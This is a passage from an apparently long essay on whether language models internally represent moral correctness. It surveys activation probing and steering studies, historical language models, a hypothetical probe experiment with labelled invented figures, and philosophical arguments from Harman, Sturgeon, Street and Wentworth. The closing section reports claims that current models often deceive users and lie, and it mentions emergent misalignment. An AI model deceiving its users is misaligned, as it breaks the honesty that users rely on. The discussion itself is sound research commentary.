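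The gaps may have a cause other than cultural difference. Changing the language could shift all of a probe's scores together, as changing from short statements to stories did for Reblitz-Richardson, and that would affect δ even if the probe still ranked the sentences well. The Chinese sentences about care might also be harder to classify than the English ones. Hu and colleagues could check for both by measuring how well each probe ranks the sentences and comparing it with a probe trained in the test language. It is also somewhat unclear whose morality the sentences represent, because Gemini wrote them without large-scale checking by people.

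A more basic problem is that the test does not deliberately include moral disagreements. Every sentence comes from a word that a dictionary lists as a virtue or a vice, and Hu and colleagues did not look for acts that English speakers condemn and Chinese speakers approve of. The overlap they found is evidence that the languages share some moral concepts, but people can share concepts and reach opposite verdicts, as abolitionists and slaveholders did.

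### Naming a country while reading activations

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) combined activations with national surveys in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They turned ten value markers from the World Values Survey into 600 two-option dilemmas. In one, an employer wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. Each dilemma's options represent opposite ends of one of the survey's two main axes, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values.

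For each axis, they took a model's activations on a dilemma followed by one option, subtracted its activations on the same dilemma followed by the other option, and averaged these differences to get a direction. They calculated one version of the direction without naming any country, and another after giving the model a prompt such as "You are a person living in Vietnam" or a longer profile built from that country's survey answers. They then tried to steer three models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, towards the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

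Steering moved the answers much further in some models than in others. Without steering, the longer profile brought answers closer to the surveys than the country's name alone did, especially for India and Vietnam. This suggests that the models had learned relevant information about these countries but did not use all of it when given only a name.

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues compare this coupling with the correlation between the two axes in people's survey answers. We would expect the coupling if the models had learned which values tend to occur together in human populations, and moral correctness does not obviously explain it. However, both axes involve family, religion and personal freedom, so overlap in subject matter may explain some of the coupling.

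These directions track values that people hold, because Dang and colleagues chose the steering strength by how close it brought the model to a country's survey results. A test of correctness would train a probe only on acts that all the countries judge alike, then apply it to acts such as divorce under different country prompts. Having the model play characters from different countries may well shift the verdicts, as political characters did in Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment. The test could also vary the language. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists the transfer of steering vectors between languages as an open question.

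### Moral change in word vectors

Opinion also varies over time. An older method of studying these changes uses word embeddings, which give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used vectors that other researchers had calculated separately for each decade from 1800 to 1999, mostly from digitised English books.

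They took lists of virtue and vice words from a dictionary based on moral foundations theory and averaged the vectors in each list. The closer a word's vector is to one of these averages, the higher its probability of belonging to that group:

P(group | word) ∝ exp(−distance to the group's average)

If "slavery" lies at a distance of 1.0 from the virtue average and 0.6 from the vice average, the method gives it a probability of e^(−0.6) ÷ (e^(−0.6) + e^(−1.0)), or 60%, of being a vice word. Xie and colleagues tested the method on word vectors from the 1990s by leaving out each dictionary word in turn, and it assigned the omitted word to the correct group 90% of the time.

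At the start of the nineteenth century, the vector for "slavery" was near the border between virtue and vice. It moved towards vice over the following 200 years, with a drop around the American Civil War. The vector for "democracy" moved from vice towards virtue. These vectors clearly carry information about changing attitudes. But a word's vector depends on the words people write near it, so it can also move when people start discussing the subject in a different context. The scores also correlated at 0.43 with ratings of how pleasant words are, so they may partly measure general evaluation.

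A method that tracks a population's attitudes will also track its prejudices, so the same data include changes that hardly anyone would now call improvements. For example, the word "jew" was among those that gained moral relevance fastest, and it became most strongly associated with degradation from the 1870s.

### Language models of the past

Full language models can judge whole acts instead of single words. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 18 historical models for *ProgressGym*, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They trained each model further on text from its century and measured its values with 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews.

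One of Qiu and colleagues' benchmarks, PG-Predict, comes closer than any other existing experiment to testing whether a system anticipates moral change. An algorithm receives preferences from one century after another and trains an assistant on them. The assistant scores higher the more closely its values match those of later centuries' models. Projecting the trend forward scored lower than following each century's preferences with one training method (30.1 against 31.7) and higher with another (29.5 against 23.3). They call these results exploratory.

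PG-Predict scores the assistant's answers and does not examine its activations. It also cannot show that a model anticipated anything without help from modern text, because Qiu and colleagues made all their historical models from Llama 3. Even the thirteenth-century model was trained on modern text before it was trained on medieval text. The researchers acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

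Newer projects avoid this problem by training models from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM and lists similar models.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends in | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
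| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | London texts from 1800 onwards |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B (several versions) | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens |

There are such models in other languages too. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces Polish models and a corpus of 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

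Some researchers hope to use these models to study past beliefs. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* mentions "reconstructing historical belief spaces" as one aim. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports a 240-person experiment in which participants who talked with a model trained on text from before 1930 became less inclined than a control group to think that people in the past were more moral. However, no published study seems to have probed the activations of any such model for moral verdicts.

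A simple study could compare talkie with the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues also trained, which has the same architecture but learned from web text. A researcher could train a probe in each model on acts that people in 1930 and today judge alike, then apply both probes to acts on which opinion has changed. If each probe matched the opinion of its model's period, both would probably be tracking approval. If the two probes agreed, their verdicts would reflect something that did not change with the training text, though it could still be a sense of harm rather than moral correctness.

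### Anticipating later moral change

A more demanding test is whether a probe in a historical model departs from the opinion of its time in the direction that opinion later took. If moral correctness has some influence on how opinion changes, a probe that tracks correctness should do this more often than chance. A probe that tracks the approval of its time should depart from it only through random error.

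With TypewriterLM, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train a probe on a few hundred acts that people in 1913 and today judge alike, such as returning a lost purse or poisoning a well. The descriptions should use vocabulary from the period.
2. Choose 200 other acts and have historians establish what most people thought of each in 1913. They should also record which acts were already in serious dispute.
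3. Have other historians establish what most people thought in 2000, without seeing the probe's verdicts.
4. Compare the acts on which the probe disagrees with the opinion of 1913 with the acts on which opinion later reversed.

The researcher should choose the acts and the later date before running the probe. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Acts | Probe's verdict and 1913 opinion | Number of acts | Opinion later reversed |
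|---|---|---|---|
| All | Disagree | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| All | Agree | 170 | 22 (13%) |
| Disputed in 1913 | Disagree | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| Disputed in 1913 | Agree | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| Settled in 1913 | Disagree | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Settled in 1913 | Agree | 145 | 5 (3%) |

The result looks impressive over all 200 acts. Opinion reversed on 40 of them (20%), so 30 disagreements chosen at random would include six reversals on average, while the probe's 30 disagreements included 18.

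Separating the disputed acts from the settled ones removes most of this success. When opinion is closely divided, a small shift can reverse the majority, so opinion on disputed acts is more likely to reverse regardless of the probe's judgment. Most of the probe's disagreements with the majority were about disputed acts. Among those acts, opinion reversed equally often whether or not the probe had agreed with the majority, so the probe did not predict which side would prevail.

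The settled acts are more informative, but they provide only one success. If a probe disagreed with the majority on five of the 150 settled acts chosen at random, those five would include at least one of the six reversals 19% of the time. A convincing result would require many more settled acts, and a probe that repeatedly disagreed with a confident majority where opinion later reversed.

Public opinion in 1913 is hard to establish because modern opinion polls did not exist. Historians would have to rely on laws, votes, newspapers and letters, which overrepresent some people. The training text has a similar bias. Digitised books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus, parliamentary debates 0.4%, and pamphlets less than 0.01%. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds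 that produced them. If the probe disagreed with historians about an act, it might be matching the opinion of people who wrote books.

The probe might instead be matching the opinion of people who wrote earlier texts. TypewriterLM's corpus starts in 1700, and most of it dates from the nineteenth century. The researcher should also check how often the probe's disagreements match the opinion of, say, 1850. If they match past opinion as often as later opinion, the probe is not anticipating later opinion.

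### Why anticipation would not establish correctness

Reformers complicate this test because their views already appear in the training text. Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery in 1688, and Xie and colleagues point to the influence of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which appeared in 1852. A model trained on text up to 1855 could represent an abolitionist's verdict on the woman in Ohio without independently inferring anything about slavery. A probe that picked up this standpoint would seem to anticipate later opinion but would actually be tracking a simulated character. None of the four models in the table could be used for that case, because all their training texts extend past the abolition of slavery in the United States.

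Classifying acts as settled or disputed only partly solves this problem, since one eloquent book can argue against a nearly unanimous majority. A stronger control would be to retrain the model without the reformers' writings. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) proposes a way to identify the texts behind changes in moral attitudes, which could help to find those writings. If the probe still classified slavery as wrong, direct imitation of abolitionists could no longer explain the result. The model might instead have applied the period's general principles about liberty and cruelty more consistently than most people did. That would be evidence for systematised approval, and perhaps for correctness if the principles were true.

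Text from after the cutoff could also reveal the answer. Levine and colleagues report that talkie has learned some details of the Second World War, although its training text should end in 1930. Old books often come with modern introductions, and an apology there for the author's racism would leak a later moral verdict. Luo and colleagues test for leakage by measuring how probable descriptions of events are under a model. TypewriterLM assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913, whereas Llama 3.1 8B shows little change across the years. This is a good check for historical facts, but a model could assign low probability to descriptions of the Second World War and still have learned later opinions about race.

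For the same reason, the test should use base models. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers while training it for conversation. They acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits, and those habits could include moral ones.

Even without leakage, a probe that predicts later moral opinion could be tracking future approval rather than correctness. A model trained on two centuries of text can learn that support for corporal punishment is falling and that support for women's suffrage is rising. Continuing those trends would be enough to anticipate many later verdicts, as the algorithms in *ProgressGym* try to do. To rule out this explanation, researchers could give more weight to reversals that broke with the trend of the preceding decades, though there may be few of them.

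Opinion also does not always improve. From 1907 onwards, many American states passed laws allowing the forced sterilisation of people whom officials considered unfit. If a researcher probed a model trained on text up to 1900, approval of forced sterilisation could count as correct when scored against respectable opinion in 1930, but would count as wrong when scored against opinion in 2000. Opinion in 2000 may not be a better standard on every question, and people in 2100 may reject some of it too.

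Qiu and colleagues try to stay neutral about which changes are good, so their benchmark counts any movement towards later values as progress. A researcher could instead list the changes that were improvements, such as the abolition of slavery, and count only those. A probe's success would then be better evidence of correctness for anyone who accepts the list. But whoever writes the list has to rely on their own moral judgment, and a probe that only matched that person's opinions would get a perfect score.

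## Whether a text predictor has reason to represent moral correctness

Every test of a moral probe has to score it against someone's verdicts. Another approach is to ask whether training would lead a language model to represent moral correctness. A base model learns only by predicting text, so it should come to represent whatever helps it predict.

### What helps prediction

For each token in the training text, the loss is

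loss = −log P(the token that actually came next).

Suppose a letter from 1850 about the woman in Ohio contains the words "What she did was", and the next word is "wicked". Raising the probability a model gives "wicked" from 10% to 50% lowers its loss from 2.30 to 0.69. Inferring that the writer lives in Charleston and supports the Fugitive Slave Act helps the model do this. Knowing whether the woman really did wrong helps only if it provides information about the next word that the rest of the letter does not.

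The size of that help is

gain = H(W | C) − H(W | C, M),

where W is the next word, C is the context, M is whether the act is right, and H is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with that information. If the context leaves a writer's verdict on some unfamiliar act at fifty-fifty, the loss is 0.69. If such writers judge correctly 80% of the time, knowing M would lower it to 0.50. M would be just as useful if they were wrong 80% of the time, since the model could predict their mistakes. It would be useless if they were right half the time.

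This calculation treats M as new information, but most philosophers think that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, such as in who gets hurt. If the context describes everything relevant, M wouldn't improve the predictions of a model with unlimited capacity. Real models have limited capacity, so a feature for correctness could still be useful as a summary of the facts that people's verdicts depend on. However, a feature for what people like the writer approve of could serve the same purpose more directly, by summarising the verdicts themselves.

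*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) expects common opinion to shape what a model learns, because a model interprets prompts using the conventions, expectations and values that human writers share. Reblitz-Richardson likewise concludes that the relations among the six moral-foundation directions reflect the statistics of the training text. The directions did not divide, as psychologists expect, into foundations that protect individuals and foundations that bind groups. However, six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

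### Wentworth's argument and a reply

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that a good enough predictor will probably contain human values as a simple concept. Neural networks that learn only to predict often represent trees simply, with a single neuron or direction. Accurate prediction doesn't require a simple representation, however. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could locate them. The same is true of a simulated forest and the concept of a tree.

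Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that is relevant far away from it. The position of each molecule in the bark makes no predictable difference to someone across the field, but the tree's height might. A model too small to track every molecule has to use such summaries. He thinks "human" is another natural abstraction, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

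Even if a language model has a concept of human values, somebody would still have to find it. Wentworth suggests that training on human labels might do this by accident. Labels are a proxy for what people value. If they are good enough to point towards human values, but too noisy for the model to work out how people produced them, the easiest way to fit them may be to use the concept the model already has. Wentworth gave this a 10% to 20% chance, assuming that the concept exists, and noted that there may be no amount of noise that meets both conditions.

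A reader replied in the comments that an excellent predictor would also contain concepts for what people *say* about values, including a separate one for each group. If the labels record what people say, those concepts will fit them better. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one group's opinion fits the labels better than human values do. If each of ten groups had an independent 30% chance of this, the probability would be 97%. Real groups overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically where the low estimate had come from.

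Mahbub and colleagues recovered the opinions of both Republicans and Democrats without using survey data, which is good evidence that models contain concepts of this kind.

Another reader proposed temporarily removing the model's concepts for what people say, so that human values would be the best remaining fit. But some groups are right about some things. If the abolitionists were right about slavery, a feature for their opinion would match a feature for correctness on questions about slavery, so removing one might well remove the other.

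Wentworth's argument is also about human values, which need not be moral. A planter's desire to keep other people enslaved was one of his values. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argues that human values and goodness are different things. Extending his earlier argument to correctness would require showing that correctness itself is a natural abstraction, meaning that it carries information about distant events, such as what people write. Philosophers have argued over a closely related question since the 1970s.

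### Whether moral facts explain moral beliefs

Gilbert Harman raised the question in *Ethics and observation* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought is evidence for protons because the best explanation of it includes a real proton, which caused the trail. Suppose instead that you see some children set fire to a cat and immediately think that it's wrong. Harman argues that to explain your thought, we need to assume that the children are burning a cat and that you have certain moral principles, but not that burning the cat really is wrong. Whether your judgment is true seems "completely irrelevant" to why you made it.

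Harman considers the possibility that the children did it *because* it was wrong. In that case, their belief that it was wrong explains what they did, and they would have done the same if the belief had been false.

If Harman is right, a model that has to predict "That's wrong!" needs to represent the cat, the petrol and the writer's principles. Representing whether the act is actually wrong would not improve the prediction, except where writers' opinions happen to match the moral facts.

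Arithmetic shows why that exception matters. Harman accepts that numbers have no effect on our senses, though he thinks observation supports mathematics indirectly, because scientists need it to explain what they see. Computing 5 + 7 still helps a language model predict text, because most people who write "5 + 7 =" go on to write 12. Moral facts could likewise help a predictor without causing anything, if writers reliably reach the right answers. But people make different mistakes in arithmetic, one writing 11 and another 13, so the correct answer is the best guess about almost any writer. Moral mistakes are more often shared. Most respectable people in Charleston made the same one about the woman in Ohio, and a feature for their opinion would predict it better than a feature for correctness.

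The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon answered that moral facts often do explain what people believe. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out his test. If an assumption is irrelevant to a fact, the fact would have been the same had the assumption been false. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat, and you would not have thought it was wrong. By this test, the wrongness is relevant to your belief.

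One of Sturgeon's historical examples, the rise of opposition to slavery, concerns a large body of text. As Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) summarises it, slavery existed throughout the New World, but vigorous opposition arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. Sturgeon thinks this was partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America. If so, a model that represented how wrong each system was could better predict where and when people wrote against it. Models trained only on old text would be a natural place to look for that benefit.

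Harman could reply that Sturgeon has changed too much. If the children burned the cat exactly as before, but this somehow weren't wrong, you would still think it was wrong. Sturgeon grants this, but says the same is true of the physicist. If her theories were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still "see" a proton.

This defends moral facts against the charge that they explain less than protons do, but a text predictor might still not need to represent them. The MIT notes raise the worry that every moral explanation has an equally good counterpart that mentions only the underlying natural facts. For example, whippings and the sale of children away from their parents can explain opposition to slavery, and a model can represent those facts. *Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) surveys the limits of Sturgeon's test but argues that explanations still need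 moral properties.

Moral naturalists, by contrast, hold that moral facts are natural facts, and on most versions of this view they can be part of causal explanations. If the wrongness of slavery consists in suffering and domination, a feature that summarises these might already represent wrongness, even if researchers call it something else.

Sturgeon also allows that we have to find out case by case whether people's judgments follow the moral facts. Someone who hates children might condemn whatever they did to the cat, and then the wrongness of the act would not explain the judgment. The same is true of some training text. Charleston newspapers, for example, would have condemned helping fugitive slaves however cruel the owner was. On Sturgeon's view, a model would gain most from representing correctness on subjects such as pointless cruelty, where writers' verdicts follow the moral facts,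 but those are also the subjects on which approval and correctness coincide.

### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that people's moral beliefs would look much the same whatever the independent moral truth was. She starts from the claim that natural selection has heavily influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think they should protect their children and return favours. Ancestors with such tendencies left more descendants than any drawn to harm their children would have. The influence is indirect, since evolution shaped basic inclinations, which culture and reflection then developed into moral beliefs.

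Realists must then say how independent moral truths relate to natural selection. If there is no relation, the values evolution gave our ancestors could match those truths only by luck, as a drifting boat might happen to reach Bermuda. Street thinks reflection doesn't solve this problem, because people can only examine some of their values by relying on others, which have the same origin.

The other option is to say that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with an "adaptive link" account, on which moral judgments spread because they prompted useful behaviour. Parents who judged that they should feed their children fed them, and more of the children survived. The adaptive link account doesn't require independent moral truths. It also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which is hard to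 explain as the perception of a truth. An animal that notices a fire avoids getting burned, but Street sees no comparable benefit in noticing an independent moral fact.

If the adaptive link account is right, a language model could predict people's moral verdicts from facts about kinship, reciprocity, group loyalty, history and culture, without representing moral truth. Moral truth would be even less useful for prediction if realism is correct and the evolutionary influences on moral judgment are unrelated to it. Most of the moral judgments in the training text would then probably be mistaken in ways unrelated to the truth, so knowing the truth would not help to predict them.

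Training a model is also a process of selection, which keeps whatever internal features lower the loss, whether or not they are accurate. This favors accurate features for geography, because the location of Paris affects a great deal of text. Anyone who expects the same for moral truth needs some version of the tracking account, at least for the people who wrote the text. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends one by arguing that the three main objections to it fail. If Artiga is right, Street's argument gives no reason to expect a predictor to ignore moral truth.

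Street rejects realism rather than concluding that most moral judgments are false, and favours views on which moral truth depends on our attitudes. If correctness is idealised human approval, the target for a probe is a hypothetical judgment rather than the one people recorded. Prediction still gives a model some reason to represent hypothetical judgments, because people sometimes write about changing their minds after hearing an argument.

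### Computing correctness, representing it and recognising it

Even if moral facts do help to predict text, it is easy to run together three claims about what a model contains:

- Correctness is *computable* if it follows from things that the model represents.
- It is *represented* if the model has a feature for correctness itself.
- It is *recognisable* if researchers who found that feature could tell what it was.

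A linear probe can compute different moral rules from the same represented facts. A toy model, for example, might represent three yes-or-no facts about an act: whether it harms someone (h), whether everyone affected consents (c), and whether it deceives anyone (d). Under the consent rule, an act is wrong if it deceives anyone or if it harms someone without the consent of everyone affected. Under the harm rule, any harm or deception is wrong. A linear probe can compute the consent rule as h − c + 2d and the harm rule as h + d, where a score above 0.5 means "wrong".

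| Act | h, c, d | Consent rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging a stranger | 1, 0, 0 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong |
| Cheating at cards for no money | 0, 0, 1 | 2, wrong | 1, wrong |
| Cutting a willing friend's hair | 0, 1, 0 | −1, not wrong | 0, not wrong |
| Boxing between willing adults | 1, 1, 0 | 0, not wrong | 1, wrong |

The three facts have eight possible combinations, and the rules disagree only about the one in the last row. If either rule is correct, correctness can be computed from the model's activations. But the model may have no feature that combines the three facts in that way, just as Wentworth's simulation of molecules has no part that stands for values. A probe that does combine them gives the right answer because someone chose the right weights, and we can't tell from the activations which weights are right.

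Suppose the model also predicts the writing of two groups, each following one of the rules, and has a feature for each group's verdict. One of these features matches moral correctness on every act. Steering along either feature could change what the model writes about boxing, which would confirm that the model uses both. But researchers could not tell which feature matches correctness unless they already knew whether boxing is wrong. They would face the same problem in a real dispute, such as the one over assisted dying.

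Computability is the easiest of the three claims to accept. If moral facts depend on other facts, a model that represents a situation well enough could, at least in principle, compute what is morally correct in it. Because this shows only what a model could compute, it gives little support to the other two claims.

Wentworth doubts that researchers would recognise human values even if they were "right under our noses". Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows what type of thing human values are. They might be a score for each act, a ranking of outcomes, or a function that takes a person and a situation and returns a reason.

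A single direction also carries little information on its own. A direction for "elephant" works because the rest of the model connects it to trunks, ivory and zoos. Researchers who found a candidate direction for moral correctness would therefore have to examine what activates it and what it affects. They could rule it out if it responded mainly to who was speaking. A direction that responded to harm and consent regardless of the speaker would be a better candidate, though a human simulator that applied most people's principles would respond to the same things.

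Moral naturalism could make a representation of goodness easier to recognize if it defined goodness in other terms. If goodness were pleasure, for example, researchers could check a candidate against reports of pleasure, and the component that Freire and colleagues found in text embeddings would be a promising start. But naturalists need not offer such a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes "one-term naturalism", on which goodness is a natural property and "goodness" is the only term for it. If that view is right, researchers could find the right feature and have no independent description to compare it with.

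### A disagreement about current models

In 2026, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argued in *Dialogue* that language models have already learned what it is to be good. *Dialogue* is an unedited conversation with Gabriel Alfour about whether there is a natural abstraction of Good. Davidad thinks the most advanced models grasped this abstraction and stopped "merely mirroring human values" somewhere between the capabilities of GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

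His explanation is that training rewards learning nearly all human concepts and correcting them by finding more coherent explanations, because this is the most efficient way to become capable. If this applies to morality, a model's concept of goodness would be better than that of the people who wrote its training text. Street would object that such corrections start from the same human judgments. Greater coherence could also produce only a more systematic version of what people approve of, or values like those of the coherent eccentrics Street describes.

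Most of davidad's evidence comes from talking to models. He says people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours, and that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture the quality at all. He also cites the spread of bad behaviour in emergent misalignment as evidence that models can apply moral concepts far beyond the examples they learned from. That seems right, but a model with a general feature for what people condemn, or for the character of a villain, would generalise the same way.

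Davidad concedes that models still often deceive their users. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in an exam, and he blames the deception on hostile instructions and how developers reward models for coding. The comparison is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test, because good behaviour counts as evidence for the claim while bad behaviour barely counts against it.

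Alfour replies that neither humans nor models have discovered such a concept. If they had, he would expect progress on abortion, eugenics and how to handle extreme concentrations of power. He reports that models regularly lie to him and give contradictory answers that depend heavily on the prompt. He also distrusts conversations with models, because long exposure to a model changes a person's associations and sense of what is convincing. He thinks it is easier for models to learn how people understand goodness than to learn what goodness is.

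Alfour's demand for progress may be too strong. Davidad points out that people could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, so a real concept can go without a general theory for a long time. And if a model had the right answer on abortion, people who disagreed with it would not count that as progress. Contradictory answers are better evidence for Alfour's view, though a model could represent correctness and still give them because it writes whatever suits the character in the prompt.

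In a comment similar to the reply to Wentworth, a reader of the dialogue suggests that models have learned what each school of thought considers good and present the dominant school's view as their own. The reader says that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes took the position prevalent in the language of the question.

Neither side's evidence comes from activations. Davidad comes closest when he conjectures that training on code has linked coding with amorality in Claude's "latent space", meaning its internal representations, but he cites no measurement. Kozlowski and colleagues did measure activations, and found that a moral probe's outputs on disputed acts changed with the political character Llama 3.1 8B was playing. That looks more like mirroring than a grasp of what is good. But Llama 3.1 8B is much less capable than the models davidad has in mind, so he could accept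 the result and say it describes a model from before the change.
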